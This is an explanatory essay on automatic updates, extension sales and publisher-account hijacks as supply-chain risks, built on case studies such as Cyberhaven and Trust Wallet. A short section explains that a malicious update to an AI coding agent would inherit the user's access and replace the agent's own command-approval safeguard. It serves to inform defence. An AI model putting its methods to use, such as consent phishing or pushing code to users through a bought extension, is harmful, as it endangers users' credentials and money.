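# Automatic updates and changes of ownership as security risks for AI agent software

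## How automatic updates work and whom they require users to trust

An automatic update is a new version of a program that downloads and installs itself. Browser extensions (small add-on programs that run inside a web browser, such as ad blockers and password managers) have updated this way for years, and many AI agents now do too. Automatic updates get security fixes to people who would never look for them, but they also let whoever controls the releases change what the program does on every machine that has it. The update channel is the path by which new code or instructions reach software already on a machine, and the publisher is the person or company entitled to release new versions through it.

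In practice, a user who installs such a program accepts both the current version and every later version the publisher sends. The written terms can include little about later versions. Under the July 2020 terms of the Chrome Web Store, which offers extensions for the Chrome browser, Google (2020) takes no responsibility for products from other sources and may screen them but is not obliged to. The terms require users to accept automatic updates, in some circumstances "without further notice", but only for products that Google developed. A user who installs an independent developer's ad blocker still accepts its future versions, because the browser installs them automatically even though that clause does not cover them.

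### One update, step by step

To fix a bug in a Chrome extension, the publisher edits the source code, which uses the same languages as web pages, and packs it together with the manifest, a file that lists the extension's name, its version number, the permissions it needs and the scripts it runs. A permission is a power that the user or the browser has granted to a program, such as reading every web page. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) explains that the browser receives a ZIP archive with an extra header that protects its integrity and authenticity.

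The publisher then logs in to the store's developer dashboard and uploads the new archive, which must have a higher version number than the last one, according to Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item*. This login is the publisher account, a term that also covers any token or key that lets someone release a version. Google automatically signs every extension on upload with a key that the store manages. So by default, anyone who gets into the dashboard can submit a package for signing and publication, as Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) acknowledges. Since May 2025, publishers have had the option of registering their own key, after which the store rejects any upload not signed with it.

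The next step is store review, in which a store checks a version before or after it goes out. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* describes a mix of manual and automated checks that is the same for every publisher, however long established. New developers, dangerous permission requests and large code changes may get a closer look. Most reviews take a few days, but some take weeks. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, reported that a surge in submissions had lengthened reviews before Google brought review times back to normal.

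A few updates skip review. Some extensions, including ad blockers, filter web traffic using lists of fixed rules. Under Google's *Skip review for eligible changes*, an update that changes only those lists, within limits Google considers safe, can go live within minutes.

Once a version passes review, the publisher can release it immediately or hold it for up to 30 days. If the extension has more than 10,000 users, the publisher can also release the version to a percentage of them first and raise the percentage later without another review.

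The rest happens on the user's computer. Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours after that, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. Developers at WonderProxy found a five-hour interval in Chrome 139's source code; Firefox's interval is 24 hours. Chrome downloads any newer version it finds. Google's *Auto update* requires the package to be signed with the same key as the installed version. Once the extension is idle, meaning that its background script has stopped and none of its own pages are open, Chrome replaces the old version, normally without the user seeing anything. If the extension stays busy, the update may have to wait until the browser restarts.

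Companies have more control over updates than individuals do. An administrator can pin an extension to one exact version, which stops Chrome from updating it further. A private user can force an update early but, without changing advanced settings, has no ordinary way to refuse one and keep the extension.

### When Chrome asks again

If an update's manifest requests a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines* for developers.

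This check compares the warning messages attached to the old and new permissions, not the permissions themselves, so an update can add some permissions without a prompt, according to *Extension Permissions*, the technical documentation of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Some permissions, such as storing data, have no message. Others are covered by broader ones the extension already has, so an extension that can reach every google.com site can add Google Maps to its list without a prompt. Chrome also records which permissions each user has granted. If version 1 of an extension had a permission, version 2 dropped it and version 3 brings it back, people who installed version 1 get no prompt, while people who started with version 2 do. Adding an optional permission never disables an extension, though the user still has to approve the permission when the extension first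 requests it.

The larger gap is that the comparison leaves out the code. An extension that reads every page to check spelling can start copying what people type after an update. This requires no new permission, so the warning stays the same and Chrome does not prompt the user.

What an update can do without new permissions depends on the permissions the extension already has, which can be extensive. When a password manager fills in a login form, the password is briefly present in the page and is then sent in a web request. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025) point out in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* that an extension can take the password from the page if it can run scripts there, or from the request if it can read outgoing requests. Of the 101,414 extensions they collected from the Chrome store in August and September 2022, 12,576 could run scripts on any web page, including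 55 with at least 500,000 users each, and 4,169 could read the contents of any request. The researchers expect only a small percentage to be malicious, but an update could make any of them malicious without triggering a new warning.

Gautam and colleagues also see permissions as some protection, because an attacker who compromises an extension cannot change its manifest. That seems wrong for the Chrome store, since the manifest is part of the package and Google gives publishers instructions for uploading a changed one. The attacker's obstacle is the permission prompt, which stops the extension and alerts its users. The prompt is a real obstacle if the extension had few permissions, but hardly one if it could already read everything.

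The prompt can also drive users away from honest publishers. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* reports that those users left within days of an update that needed one more permission, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. Users evidently react to the prompt, which is encouraging, but a publisher who has heard such a story has a reason to request broad permissions from the start, and every later update then inherits them.

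### Why updates are automatic at all

Leaving updates off is also risky, because attackers often exploit known flaws before people fix them. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, keeps a list of flaws exploited in real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined the 495 flaws added to the list in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, the first evidence of exploitation came on or before the day the flaw appeared in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. For another 15%, it came within 31 days, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). By comparison, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days among the more than 13,000 organisations that Verizon studied in 2025, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reported.

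A patch may come out before or after a flaw enters the catalogue, and no update can prevent an attack that happens before a patch exists. A third of VulnCheck's list concerns systems for running websites, so it is a poor guide to the danger of updating an ad blocker late. Still, attackers did use the flaws on the list, and for more than a third of them the attacks had begun within a month of publication. Someone who turns updates off to avoid a malicious one takes on the risk of unpatched flaws instead, which is older and better documented.

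### How a trusted channel turns

A malicious update is a new version that works against the user and is sent through the normal update channel. Only someone with the right to release updates can send one, and there are three ways to have that right.

An acquisition here means any transfer of control over a program to a new party, through sale of the program, sale of the company or a handover from one maintainer to another. Amit Agarwal sold the Chrome extension Add to Feedly for a four-figure sum, and a month later the new owner pushed out an update that added hidden advertising and no new features or fixes, as Digital Trends reported in 2014.

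An attacker can also take control through a hijack, which means using a publisher's release rights without the publisher's consent, usually through the publisher's account. *Mega Chrome Extension Compromised* (Brangers, 2018) reports that in September 2018 an attacker got into the store account of the cloud storage company MEGA and uploaded an altered version of its extension, which was available for roughly four hours.

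The original publisher can also change what the software does, without any sale or break-in. It might run short of money and start collecting data, or it might have planned the change from the beginning and waited until it had enough users.

Chrome cannot distinguish these cases from one another or from a bug fix, because each update arrives through the right account with a valid signature. The signature identifies the channel but doesn't reveal the sender's intentions. A separate upload key held by the publisher can stop a thief who has only the dashboard password, but it can't stop a malicious update from the publisher or from a buyer who received the key in the sale.

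### The same channel with an AI agent at the end

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions with tools, files or accounts. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits the files in a software project and runs commands to test the result.

A plugin or skill is an add-on that gives an agent new instructions, scripts or tools. It is like a browser extension, except that part of it may be plain text for the model to follow.

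A tool server is a program that provides an agent with tools, such as those for searching a mailbox or querying a database. It also provides text descriptions of the tools, which the model uses to select when to call them. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools.

Several agents already update themselves much as extensions do. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, updates in the background if the user chose the native installation, though the user can pick a delayed release channel or turn updates off. Augment Code's coding agent, Auggie, checks for a newer version each time it starts in interactive mode and upgrades without prompting, according to the company's *Automatic Updates*. Developers can choose a different default, and the agent OpenClaw has its automatic updater off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic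 updates*.

The update mechanism is familiar, but a malicious update to a coding agent could reach more than one to a browser extension. The browser keeps an extension away from other extensions' data and enforces its permissions from outside. A coding agent often runs with the user's own access to the computer, so a malicious update would start with access to documents, saved credentials, the command line and accounts where the user is already logged in. There may also be no outside program that, like Chrome, compares the new version's permissions with the old ones. Many agents ask the user before they run a command, but where the agent itself does the asking, that safeguard is part of the program that the update replaces. Users can restore some outside control by running the agent in an isolated environment.

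### What incident figures count

Reports of malicious updates often give the software's total number of users, which is easily mistaken for the number of victims. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2017 case in which attackers compromised eight extensions with over 4.8 million users between them and used them to steal login credentials. The 4.8 million is the number of people the updates could have reached, not the number who had credentials stolen.

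Before a malicious update can steal from a user, the user's browser must download it during the exposure window, the period when it is available. The extension must then become idle, or the browser restart, so that the update installs. Finally, the user must do whatever the code is written to exploit, such as logging in to a particular site. If the window lasts four hours, as MEGA's did, and browsers check for updates every five hours, as WonderProxy found, a browser that runs all day has about a four-in-five chance of checking within the window, while one that stays closed throughout has none. Publishers can often estimate how many people ran the malicious version, because the store's dashboard shows them how many daily users each version has. That number would be far more informative than the installed base, though it still wouldn't show how many thefts occurred.

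The source and unit of a count also matter. Gautam and colleagues cite two more figures, from Awake and Cato, which both sell network security. Awake identified 111 malicious extensions with over 32 million downloads, but one person can account for several downloads. Cato classed 87 of the 551 extensions on its customers' networks as malicious, a count that doesn't measure how many people used them. The number of installations can also understate the harm. If a malicious update takes an administrator's password from a single browser, that password may open the records of people who never installed the extension.

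## Extensions sold to new owners

The simplest way to gain control of an extension's update channel is to buy the extension. The sale is usually legal, the seller gives up the release rights willingly, and the buyer gets the existing users along with the program.

### How a sale works

Extensions are sold openly. Flippa, a marketplace for websites and online businesses, has a category for browser extensions and other plugins, and ExtensionHub is a marketplace for extensions and their user bases. One seller on Flippa advertised a portfolio of extensions with 60,000 weekly users as "never monetized", which is a selling point because nobody has yet tested how much money the users could bring in.

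TrustMRR's June 2026 listing *Google Lens Chrome Extension* shows what a buyer typically gets. The extension was three months old, let people search the web with images, and had 14,000 weekly users and no revenue. The seller offered the source code, a transfer of the Chrome Web Store account and a handover call. The listing also mentioned the extension's Featured badge, which Google awards after its own evaluation and which stays useful to the next owner.

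Other deals start with an unsolicited email. Bailey's *Re: Selling your extension* reproduces one that promised the developer up to $1,000 a month per 5,000 users for adding a search product. That email offered to share revenue, but developers also get offers to buy their extensions. Buying mainly gives the buyer more control, because an owner can release any code, while a partner needs the developer to keep releasing the partner's code.

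John Tuckner, founder of the browser extension security company Secure Annex, bought an extension to see how easy it was. According to CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises*, he paid $50 for Website Blocker and $5 to transfer it in the Chrome Web Store, then submitted an update that reached existing users hours later. The update was a prank that redirected one web address to a Rick Astley video. Users got no prompt because the extension already had the permission it needed. Tuckner pointed out that the same permission could have sent people from an Office 365 login page to a fake one.

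An open-source licence doesn't change much when an extension is sold. Anyone may copy the code, but only the holder of the publisher account can send a new version to the people who have the extension installed. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) argues that this makes the account the real property, since one person can sell it, along with access to the users, even if the code belongs to a community of contributors.

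Users are unlikely to notice when an extension is sold. Chrome doesn't notify them of the change of owner, according to Make Tech Easier. The developer's name or email address on the store page may change, but few people revisit the page for something they installed years ago. Under New Management, a free extension, was designed to compare developer details over time and show a red badge when they changed, but in October 2024 a user wrote in its Chrome Web Store reviews that it no longer seemed to work. Even a working version might miss a sale in which the seller hands over the login to the whole account, because the listed details could stay the same.

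### Why developers sell

Most of the reasons developers give for selling are ordinary. The seller of the Google Lens extension needed money for education, according to a version of the listing that TrustMRR updated a few days later. Hugo Xu, who made the ad-blocking extensions Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, could no longer keep up with websites finding new ways around the filters, according to McConnell. Xu sold both to a group of unnamed developers, who immediately began collecting data from Nano Defender's more than 200,000 users.

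Maintaining an extension is usually unpaid, and the work grows with the number of users. Krebs on Security (2021) describes Hao Nguyen, who spent at least ten years on ModHeader, a tool for testing websites with more than 400,000 users. Nguyen tried advertising, which earned little and made users angry. Nguyen then made a deal with Infatica, a company that pays extension developers to include code that routes its customers' web traffic through users' browsers. Users left bad reviews within days, and Nguyen removed that code too. Google had announced in 2020 that it was ending paid extensions in its store, which removed one of the few honest ways to charge users.

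Nguyen also ran a site that tracked more than 150,000 extensions and listed over 100,000 of them as effectively abandoned or not updated in more than two years. Many of their developers might accept an offer, but letting them sell can also help users. An extension without a maintainer gets no security fixes, so a new owner who wants to look after it is better than none. A seller looking for such an owner has little to go on besides the buyer's claims.

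Some buyers don't seem to be interested in an extension's users. *How I sold a chrome extension for $1000* (2022) describes the sale of Browser Stories, which had just over 100 registered users and drew an offer the day after its developer listed it. The buyer was probably paying for the code or the idea, since an attacker could have bought far more users for the same money than this sale provided at roughly $10 each.

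### What the users are worth to different buyers

An honest buyer of a free extension has to recover the purchase price from users who are used to paying nothing, so the extension is worth more to a dishonest buyer, who can make money from those users without their consent.

A rough calculation for an extension with 50,000 active users, the minimum that Infatica looked for, illustrates the difference. Some of the numbers are invented, so the result is not an estimate of what anyone has earned.

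- Suppose an honest buyer adds a paid tier, and 1% of users pay $3 a month, the assumption in the Google Lens listing. That brings in $1,500 a month before costs.
- Infatica offered $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 active users, or $750 to $2,250 in total. No user has to pay anything.
- The search offer that Bailey received works out at up to $200 per 1,000 users, or as much as $10,000 a month.
- Suppose a thief drains the cryptocurrency wallets of one user in 10,000, at $5,000 each. Both of these figures are invented. Five victims would bring in $25,000, more than 16 months of the honest buyer's revenue.

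If the honest buyer would pay one year's revenue, $18,000, then on these numbers the thief can match the bid and still profit after one round of thefts. The thief also has no reason to pay for support or new features, and can reuse the same malicious code in the next extension.

The real gap could be smaller. The middle two figures come from sales pitches and may be too high. Nguyen expected at least $1,500 a month from Infatica, although its lowest advertised rate would have paid $6,000 for 400,000 active users. Perhaps far fewer of the 400,000 were active. A thief also risks having the store remove the extension before it earns anything. And a legitimate company may pay well above current revenue if it wants the users for a product it already sells.

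Still, I suspect bidding wars matter less than the calculation implies. Many extensions earn nothing, so a legitimate buyer has little reason to offer much, and a developer tired of maintaining one may get only a single offer. Tuckner, for example, bought Website Blocker for $50.

Some developers doubt that buyers are simply planning an attack. Velichkov (2024), in *Online companies buying extensions?*, reasonably argued that a new owner would probably have to request extra permissions and would have to go through store review again. He is right about the review, but whether a new owner needs extra permissions depends on the extension. Tuckner's purchase shows that a buyer can choose one whose existing permissions are enough.

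### What buyers have done

One early case is Particle, a Chrome extension for customising YouTube. Bleeping Computer reported in July 2017 that the developer had sold Particle and the new owner had turned it into adware, software that makes money by inserting advertising. The new version asked for broader permissions, which alerted some users.

Page Ruler, a browser extension for measuring objects on web pages, had about 400,000 downloads. Its developer had sold it, and Krebs on Security (2020) traced a compromise of a health insurer's website to the extension. An employee had edited the site in a browser with Page Ruler installed, and the extension quietly injected code into the page they were editing.

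The Great Suspender saved memory by suspending unused browser tabs, and it had around two million users. In June 2020 its creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred the code repository and the store rights to a new maintainer. The announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't identify the buyer. In October the new owner used the Chrome store to release a version that didn't match the public code and had no list of changes.

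McConnell, one of the few users who investigated, explains that the new version downloaded and ran a script from a domain posing as Open Web Analytics, a legitimate tool for measuring web traffic. Anyone who visited the address directly got a harmless copy of that tool, so the investigators could not determine exactly what the script did in users' browsers. They suspected advertising fraud and feared that the script might steal logins. The owner released a clean version a month later, but most installations kept the malicious one, apparently because it had disabled its own updates. Google removed the extension from users' browsers on 4 February 2021, about four months after the malicious release.

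Outsiders could follow the sale of QuickLens, another extension for searching with Google Lens, almost from the start. The developer published it on 9 October 2025 and listed it for sale on ExtensionHub two days later. The Hacker News reported that the owner shown in the store changed on 1 February 2026 and that the malicious version followed on 17 February, when QuickLens had about 7,000 users. The extension still worked as before, but it also removed security headers, the instructions a website sends to tell the browser which scripts to block, and fetched new code from a server every five minutes.

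HEAL Security's *Pixel Perfect Extension Abuse Enables Covert Script Injection and Security Header Removal* adds that the buyer, "LLC Quick Lens", had no verifiable presence online, and that the update requested two new permissions. The article calls the update silent but also reports that most users saw a standard permission prompt. If the prompt appeared, only users who accepted it ran the new code, probably fewer than 7,000 people.

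The same developer had made ShotBird, a screenshot tool with about 800 users, which also changed owners and became malicious. In *From a Sophisticated Browser-Extension Supply-Chain Compromise to a VibeCoded Twist*, the independent researcher monxresearch-sec (2026) found that the extension recorded what people typed into forms, including passwords and card numbers, and displayed fake Chrome updates. On at least one Windows computer, the fake update led to a script that looked for saved passwords both in and outside the browser. The researcher attributes the malicious versions of ShotBird and QuickLens to the same group because their control servers were built in the same way. Nothing in these reports shows that the original developer knew what the buyers intended.

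LayerX, which sells browser security, found a separate set of extensions that shared nearly identical malicious code. For eight of them, it published the dates of the owner change and the first malicious version. The code could replace parts of any web page, including login forms, with material from the attackers' servers. According to LayerX, these extensions requested no special permissions, which also counts against Velichkov's doubt. The eight had about 159,000 installs in total, including 100,000 for PaperPanda, an extension for finding research papers.

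In August 2026 the software security company Socket described a campaign it calls Superior. In *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, Zanki (2026) counted 18 extensions for Chrome and one for Microsoft's Edge browser in the campaign. CyberInsider reported that the operator had built 14 of the 19 and acquired the other five from legitimate developers. The largest acquisition, Enable Right Click & Copy, had around 70,000 users on Chrome when the malicious code arrived, and its Edge version had about 10,000. Google removed the Chrome version, but the Edge version was still active when Socket published its findings.

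Smith notes in *Superior* that the 80,000 figure measures potential reach, not confirmed victims. The five acquisitions count the Edge version separately, so the operator seems to have bought four programs, one of them in two stores. Smith's list of five also includes QuickLens, so adding *Superior*'s total to those in the earlier reports would count it twice.

A change of ownership can lead to unwanted changes other than theft. Dark Mode Google Docs had about 500,000 installs in July 2026, more than all of the LayerX and Superior acquisitions combined. In *Dark Mode Google Docs Added Advertising After an Ownership Change*, Mosajjal compared two consecutive versions and found that the later one, released shortly after the ownership change, added a pop-up advertisement and event tracking. The existing scripts were unchanged, and the comparison did not establish that any passwords were stolen.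 Many users would object to such an update, but whether the acquisition counts as malicious depends on the definition used.

### How long buyers wait

The table gives the cases with dates, or at least limits, for both the change of owner and the first malicious version.

| Extension | Reported users or installs | Owner change | First malicious version | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Great Suspender | about 2 million | June 2020 | October 2020 | 93 to 152 |
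| PaperPanda | 100,000 | 25 September 2024 | 11 October 2024 | 16 |
| Vytal | 40,000 | 13 December 2024 | 7 February 2025 | 56 |
| CapCut Video Editor & Downloader | 6,000 | 14 April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 134 |
| PhotoExpress Editor | 5,000 | 19 July 2025 | 30 July 2025 | 11 |
| SnapConnect for Chrome | 2,000 | 19 July 2025 | 16 August 2025 | 28 |
| Internet Archive Saver | 2,000 | 19 July 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 34 |
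| Extension Canva for Chrome | 1,000 | 23 July 2025 | 27 August 2025 | 35 |
| InteractiveFics | 3,000 | 21 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 4 |
| ShotBird | 800 | after 9 December 2025 | by 5 March 2026 | at most 86 |
| QuickLens | 7,000 | 1 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | 16 |

The range for The Great Suspender is wide because only the months are known. For ShotBird, an archived store page still showed the original developer on 9 December, and computer logs recorded the malicious script running on 5 March.

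Among the nine cases with exact dates, the median delay between the sale and the appearance of malicious code is 28 days. Eight of the nine come from a single set reported by LayerX, which attributes the set either to one developer or to a criminal service that sells a ready-made kit. The median therefore mostly reflects one operation and is not a reliable estimate of the usual delay. Long delays are also easier to miss, because an investigator who finds malicious code two years after a sale may never connect it to the sale.

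In the LayerX cases, the delay between the change of owner and the malicious update seems to have depended on when the attackers were ready. They released the malicious versions only 2 to 11 days after registering the web domains those versions contacted. The CapCut extension had been under new ownership for 130 days when they registered its domain, and the malicious version came out four days later. Three of the other extensions changed owner on the same day in July 2025 but turned malicious on three different dates over the following five weeks.

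Extra scrutiny for 30 days after a sale would have covered five of the nine exactly dated cases, and 90 days would have covered eight. Coverage could be lower in future, because these buyers had no known waiting period to outlast. A buyer who knew about a 90-day watch could release the malicious version on day 91, although the extension would earn little in the meantime.

### How many sales turn out badly

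The share of sold extensions that turn malicious is unknown because nobody publishes the number of sales that end harmlessly. Security companies look for malicious code and write about what they find, so they have no reason to report a sale after which the new owner fixes some bugs and adds a paid tier.

Matt Frisbie, the developer of Under New Management, told The Register that "in nearly every case" the buyers want to rip off existing users. Frisbie knows this market well and may be right about the unsolicited offers that developers receive. But this is his impression, and his tool exists because of the problem. The offers also may not be representative of completed sales, because buyers who send hundreds of emails will make most of the offers a developer sees even if most sales go to someone else.

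The published cases above don't show how often sold extensions turn malicious. To use invented numbers, 20 malicious extensions would mean a risk of 10% if 200 were sold that year, but 0.5% if 4,000 were. Google could estimate the rate much more accurately because its store handles the transfers and it knows which extensions it later removed for malware. Sales in which the whole account changes hands would be harder to count.

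## Stolen publisher accounts

An attacker can also take over an update channel by stealing the publisher's release rights instead of buying them. Public incident reports describe publishers who typed a password into a fake login page, approved a malicious application or let a release key leak.

### Fake login pages

In the summer of 2017, phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to trick the recipient, led developers of Chrome extensions to fake pages that collected their Google logins. Proofpoint's *Threat actor goes on a Chrome extension hijacking spree* found evidence that one attacker had altered six extensions this way, and suspected the same of two VPN extensions. The altered versions swapped the advertisements on web pages, showed fake warnings that the computer needed repair, and stole logins for Cloudflare, a company that helps run many websites. SecurityWeek reported that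 more than 4.7 million users were exposed. ITPro's *Hack on popular Chrome plugin spams ads to one million users* reported that over a million of them used Web Developer, and that its author, Chris Pederick, publicly warned them to update to a clean version.

A hijacked extension can steal the logins needed to hijack others. Sophos (2018) reported that the malicious MEGA extension of September 2018 stole passwords for several sites, including the Google logins that developers use to enter the Chrome store. The malicious version requested many more permissions than the clean one, and Neowin's *Mega's Chrome extension suffers breach, steals user credentials and crypto keys* points out that existing users had to accept these before it could run. It is therefore uncertain how many users were affected.

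Two-factor login requires a code or a device as well as a password, so a stolen password is much less useful. It did not help in the best-documented hijack, because the attacker did not need the password.

### Why a consent screen can defeat two-factor login

Many services use a standard called OAuth to let users give an outside application limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. A scheduling app, for example, can request access to someone's Google calendar. Google then shows the user a consent screen that names the app and lists the actions it would be allowed to take. If the user agrees, Google issues the app a token, a digital credential that works for those actions.

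In consent phishing, attackers trick someone into approving a malicious application through this genuine process, as Security Boulevard's *What We Know So Far About Cyberhaven and Other Chrome Extension Attacks* (2025) explains. Two-factor login checks who is logging in, but here the right person is already logged in and approves the application by mistake. The application then uses its own token, so the attacker never has to go through a login where Google could ask for a second factor. Checking the web address doesn't help either, because the consent screen really is on Google's site.

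### The Cyberhaven hijack

Cyberhaven's software, which includes a Chrome extension, stops employees from moving company data where it shouldn't go. On 24 December 2024, attackers sent a phishing email to the extension's public support address. The email claimed that the extension was at risk of removal from the store for breaking the rules, according to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025). An employee followed the link to Google's consent screen and approved an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". The approval included permission to "see, edit, update, or publish" extensions, according to heise online's *Login data and chatGPT keys targeted*.

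The employee's account had two-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter setting for people at higher risk of attack. Cyberhaven (2024) found that the employee still got no second-factor prompt, and that the attacker never obtained the Google password. The chief executive wrote in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* (Ting, 2024) that the attack compromised the employee's "credentials", but the technical analysis is more precise on this point.

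The attacker copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4, which passed Google's store review. Ting gives these times, all in UTC:

- 01:32 on 25 December: the malicious code became active.
- 23:54 on 25 December: Cyberhaven's security team detected it.
- By 00:54 on 26 December: the team had removed the package.
- 02:50 on 26 December: the malicious code stopped being active.
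- 10:09 on 26 December: Cyberhaven notified affected customers.

The company removed the package quickly, but detecting it had taken more than 22 of the roughly 25 hours. An earlier alert would have helped far more than a faster removal. The Chrome store sends release notices to individual users of a publisher account, and Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the company now forwards them to its security team. The company also stopped employees from approving outside applications without a security review and removed several senior developers' permanent access to the store.

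The code stayed active for about two hours after the removal, probably because browsers with version 24.10.4 kept running it until they received the clean replacement, 24.10.5. Ting doesn't give a reason.

The malicious code fetched its list of target websites from the attacker's server. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. When a logged-in user visited the site, the extension copied their access token, cookies and details of any business and advertising accounts. It also checked for QR codes when the user clicked, which Cyberhaven believes was meant to help the attacker get past Facebook's login checks.

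The 400,000 users that news reports often describe as affected by the hijack are all the people who had the extension. SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024) traces the number to the extension's store listing. Cyberhaven said the malicious version reached "a portion of our customer base" but gave no number. A browser left running for the whole 25 hours would have checked for updates about five times, but many work computers were probably off on Christmas Day.

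The number of thefts would be smaller still. The extension left one record in the browser when it downloaded its settings and a second only when it sent data out, so an investigator could tell a machine that had merely run the code from one that had probably lost data. Cyberhaven did not report in its posts how many machines had the second record.

Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) reports that 0.0002% of affected machines had received settings aimed at ChatGPT. That figure is probably a mistake, since it comes to less than one machine even if all 400,000 were affected. The settings couldn't send any data. Cyberhaven and its outside investigators, Booz Allen Hamilton, suspected that they had come by accident from another hijacked extension that used the same server.

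### The wider campaign

Other extension developers had received similar emails. By 1 January 2025, the extension analysis service ExtensionTotal had counted 36 extensions with data-stealing code and about 2.6 million users in total, according to The Record's *Hackers target dozens of VPN and AI extensions for Google Chrome*. SC Media's *More details on widespread Chrome extension compromise emerge* reports at least 35. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Chrome Extension Supply Chain Attack* (2025) counts 35 besides Cyberhaven's, which may explain the difference.

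These totals probably include extensions that nobody hijacked. John Tuckner of Secure Annex listed 29 extensions, but he and Wladimir Palant, the founder of Adblock Plus, later found that some developers had added the data-gathering code themselves. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* reported that the code came in a ready-made package for earning money from an extension.

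The dates on Tuckner's list help separate the phishing wave from the other cases. RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* reproduces the list with user numbers, which total about 2.6 million, including Cyberhaven's 400,000. Visual Effects for Google Meet accounts for 900,000 of them, but its malicious version dates from June 2023. The 16 extensions that turned malicious in December 2024 had about 1.3 million users. That figure is probably a better estimate of the phishing wave's potential reach, although some of the earlier cases may also have been hijacks.

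The attackers had prepared for at least several weeks. They registered a separate web domain for each extension, usually with a name similar to the extension's, which made the cases easier to connect. DomainTools found 18 domains that had pointed to the same server address as Cyberhaven's attacker since 5 November 2024, most of them only from the last week of December. The domains also had similar registration details.

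The evidence for an earlier start is weaker. DomainTools found fake login pages from February 2024 on servers that were probably related, but one page seemed to imitate Facebook's tool for businesses, and DomainTools couldn't tell how victims would have reached the pages. BleepingComputer found related web addresses from March 2024, which SC Media describes as a possible test. Heise online reported that the security company Sekoia suspects the campaign began in 2023. Tuckner's list also goes back to 2023, but some of its early entries could be extensions whose developers added the code themselves.

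DomainTools thinks the attackers were more likely criminals than a government, which fits their interest in advertising accounts. One of the domains it lists combines the words "extension", "buy" and "sell". The same group may also have been making offers to developers, though the domain name is weak evidence of this.

### The leaked key at Trust Wallet

Many publishers use a program to upload new versions. The program identifies itself to the store with an API key, a secret string that works without anyone logging in, so the upload doesn't require a second factor. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it until the publisher cancels it. Attackers have also used stolen publishing access against AI agent tools.

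Trust Wallet makes software for storing and spending cryptocurrency. On 24 December 2025 an attacker released version 2.68 of its Chrome extension, which stole the secret data that controls users' wallets. Trust Wallet has "high confidence" that the theft began with Sha1-Hulud, an attack in November 2025 that spread through malicious packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. That attack exposed secrets from the company's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and these gave the attacker the extension's source code and the key for uploading to the Chrome store.

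The attacker could therefore alter the real source code and upload the result directly. Google's review approved it, and the store released it automatically. Trust Wallet's own mandatory review was part of the company's release process, which the attacker bypassed. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the chief executive, Eowyn Chen, gave a similar explanation while the investigation was still under way.

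At least three weeks passed between the leak and the malicious release. Cancelling the key during that time would have blocked this upload, but the company didn't say in its account of the incident when it learned of the leak. The separate upload key that Google has offered since May 2025 might also have stopped it, if Trust Wallet had registered one and kept it where the attacker couldn't reach it.

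Trust Wallet identified 2,520 drained wallet addresses and about $8.5 million in losses, or roughly $3,400 per address. Early public estimates were $6 million to $7 million, according to Wright's *Hidden script caught harvesting private keys as Trust Wallet issues emergency warning*. BlockSec's *#7 Trust Wallet Incident* (2026) also gives $8.5 million, though it may have taken the figure from the company. Trust Wallet had received more than 5,000 claims for reimbursement, but it believes many were duplicates or attempts to take victims' money. The attacker's wallets don't reliably show the losses either, because they also received money from victims unrelated to Trust Wallet.

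Independent investigators publicly reported the thefts on 25 December. That day, Trust Wallet re-released the clean code from version 2.67 as version 2.69. The company waited until this version was available to make a public announcement, so that users would have something safe to install. This spared users some confusion, but an earlier warning not to open the extension might have saved some wallets.

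People who still had version 2.68 but first logged in after 11:00 UTC on 26 December were not affected. The attacker's server had probably stopped working by then, because friendly researchers had been flooding it with traffic. People who had logged in earlier had to move their money to new wallets even if they installed a clean update, because the attacker already had their wallet secrets.

### Why hijacks tend to end sooner than sales

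When an attacker steals a publisher's account, the honest publisher still knows which versions are genuine, hears from users when something breaks, and can usually release a clean version. If the program is sold instead, complaints go to the new owner, who may be the attacker. Google removed The Great Suspender, an extension that had been sold, about four months after its malicious version came out.

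The table shows hijacks, or apparent hijacks, whose start and end were both reported. The dates for the seven smaller extensions from December 2024 come from Tuckner's list.

| Extension | Malicious version | Fixed or removed | Approximate exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA | 4 September 2018 | 4 September 2018 | 4 hours |
| TinaMind | 15 December 2024 | 20 December 2024 | 5 days |
| Reader Mode | 18 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | less than a day |
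| Primus | 18 December 2024 | 25 December 2024 | 7 days |
| Cyberhaven | 25 December 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 25 hours |
| Internxt VPN | 25 December 2024 | 29 December 2024 | 4 days |
| Vidnoz Flex | 25 December 2024 | 29 December 2024 | 4 days |
| Castorus | 26 December 2024 | 27 December 2024 | 1 day |
| GraphQL Network Inspector | 29 December 2024 | 30 December 2024 | 1 day |
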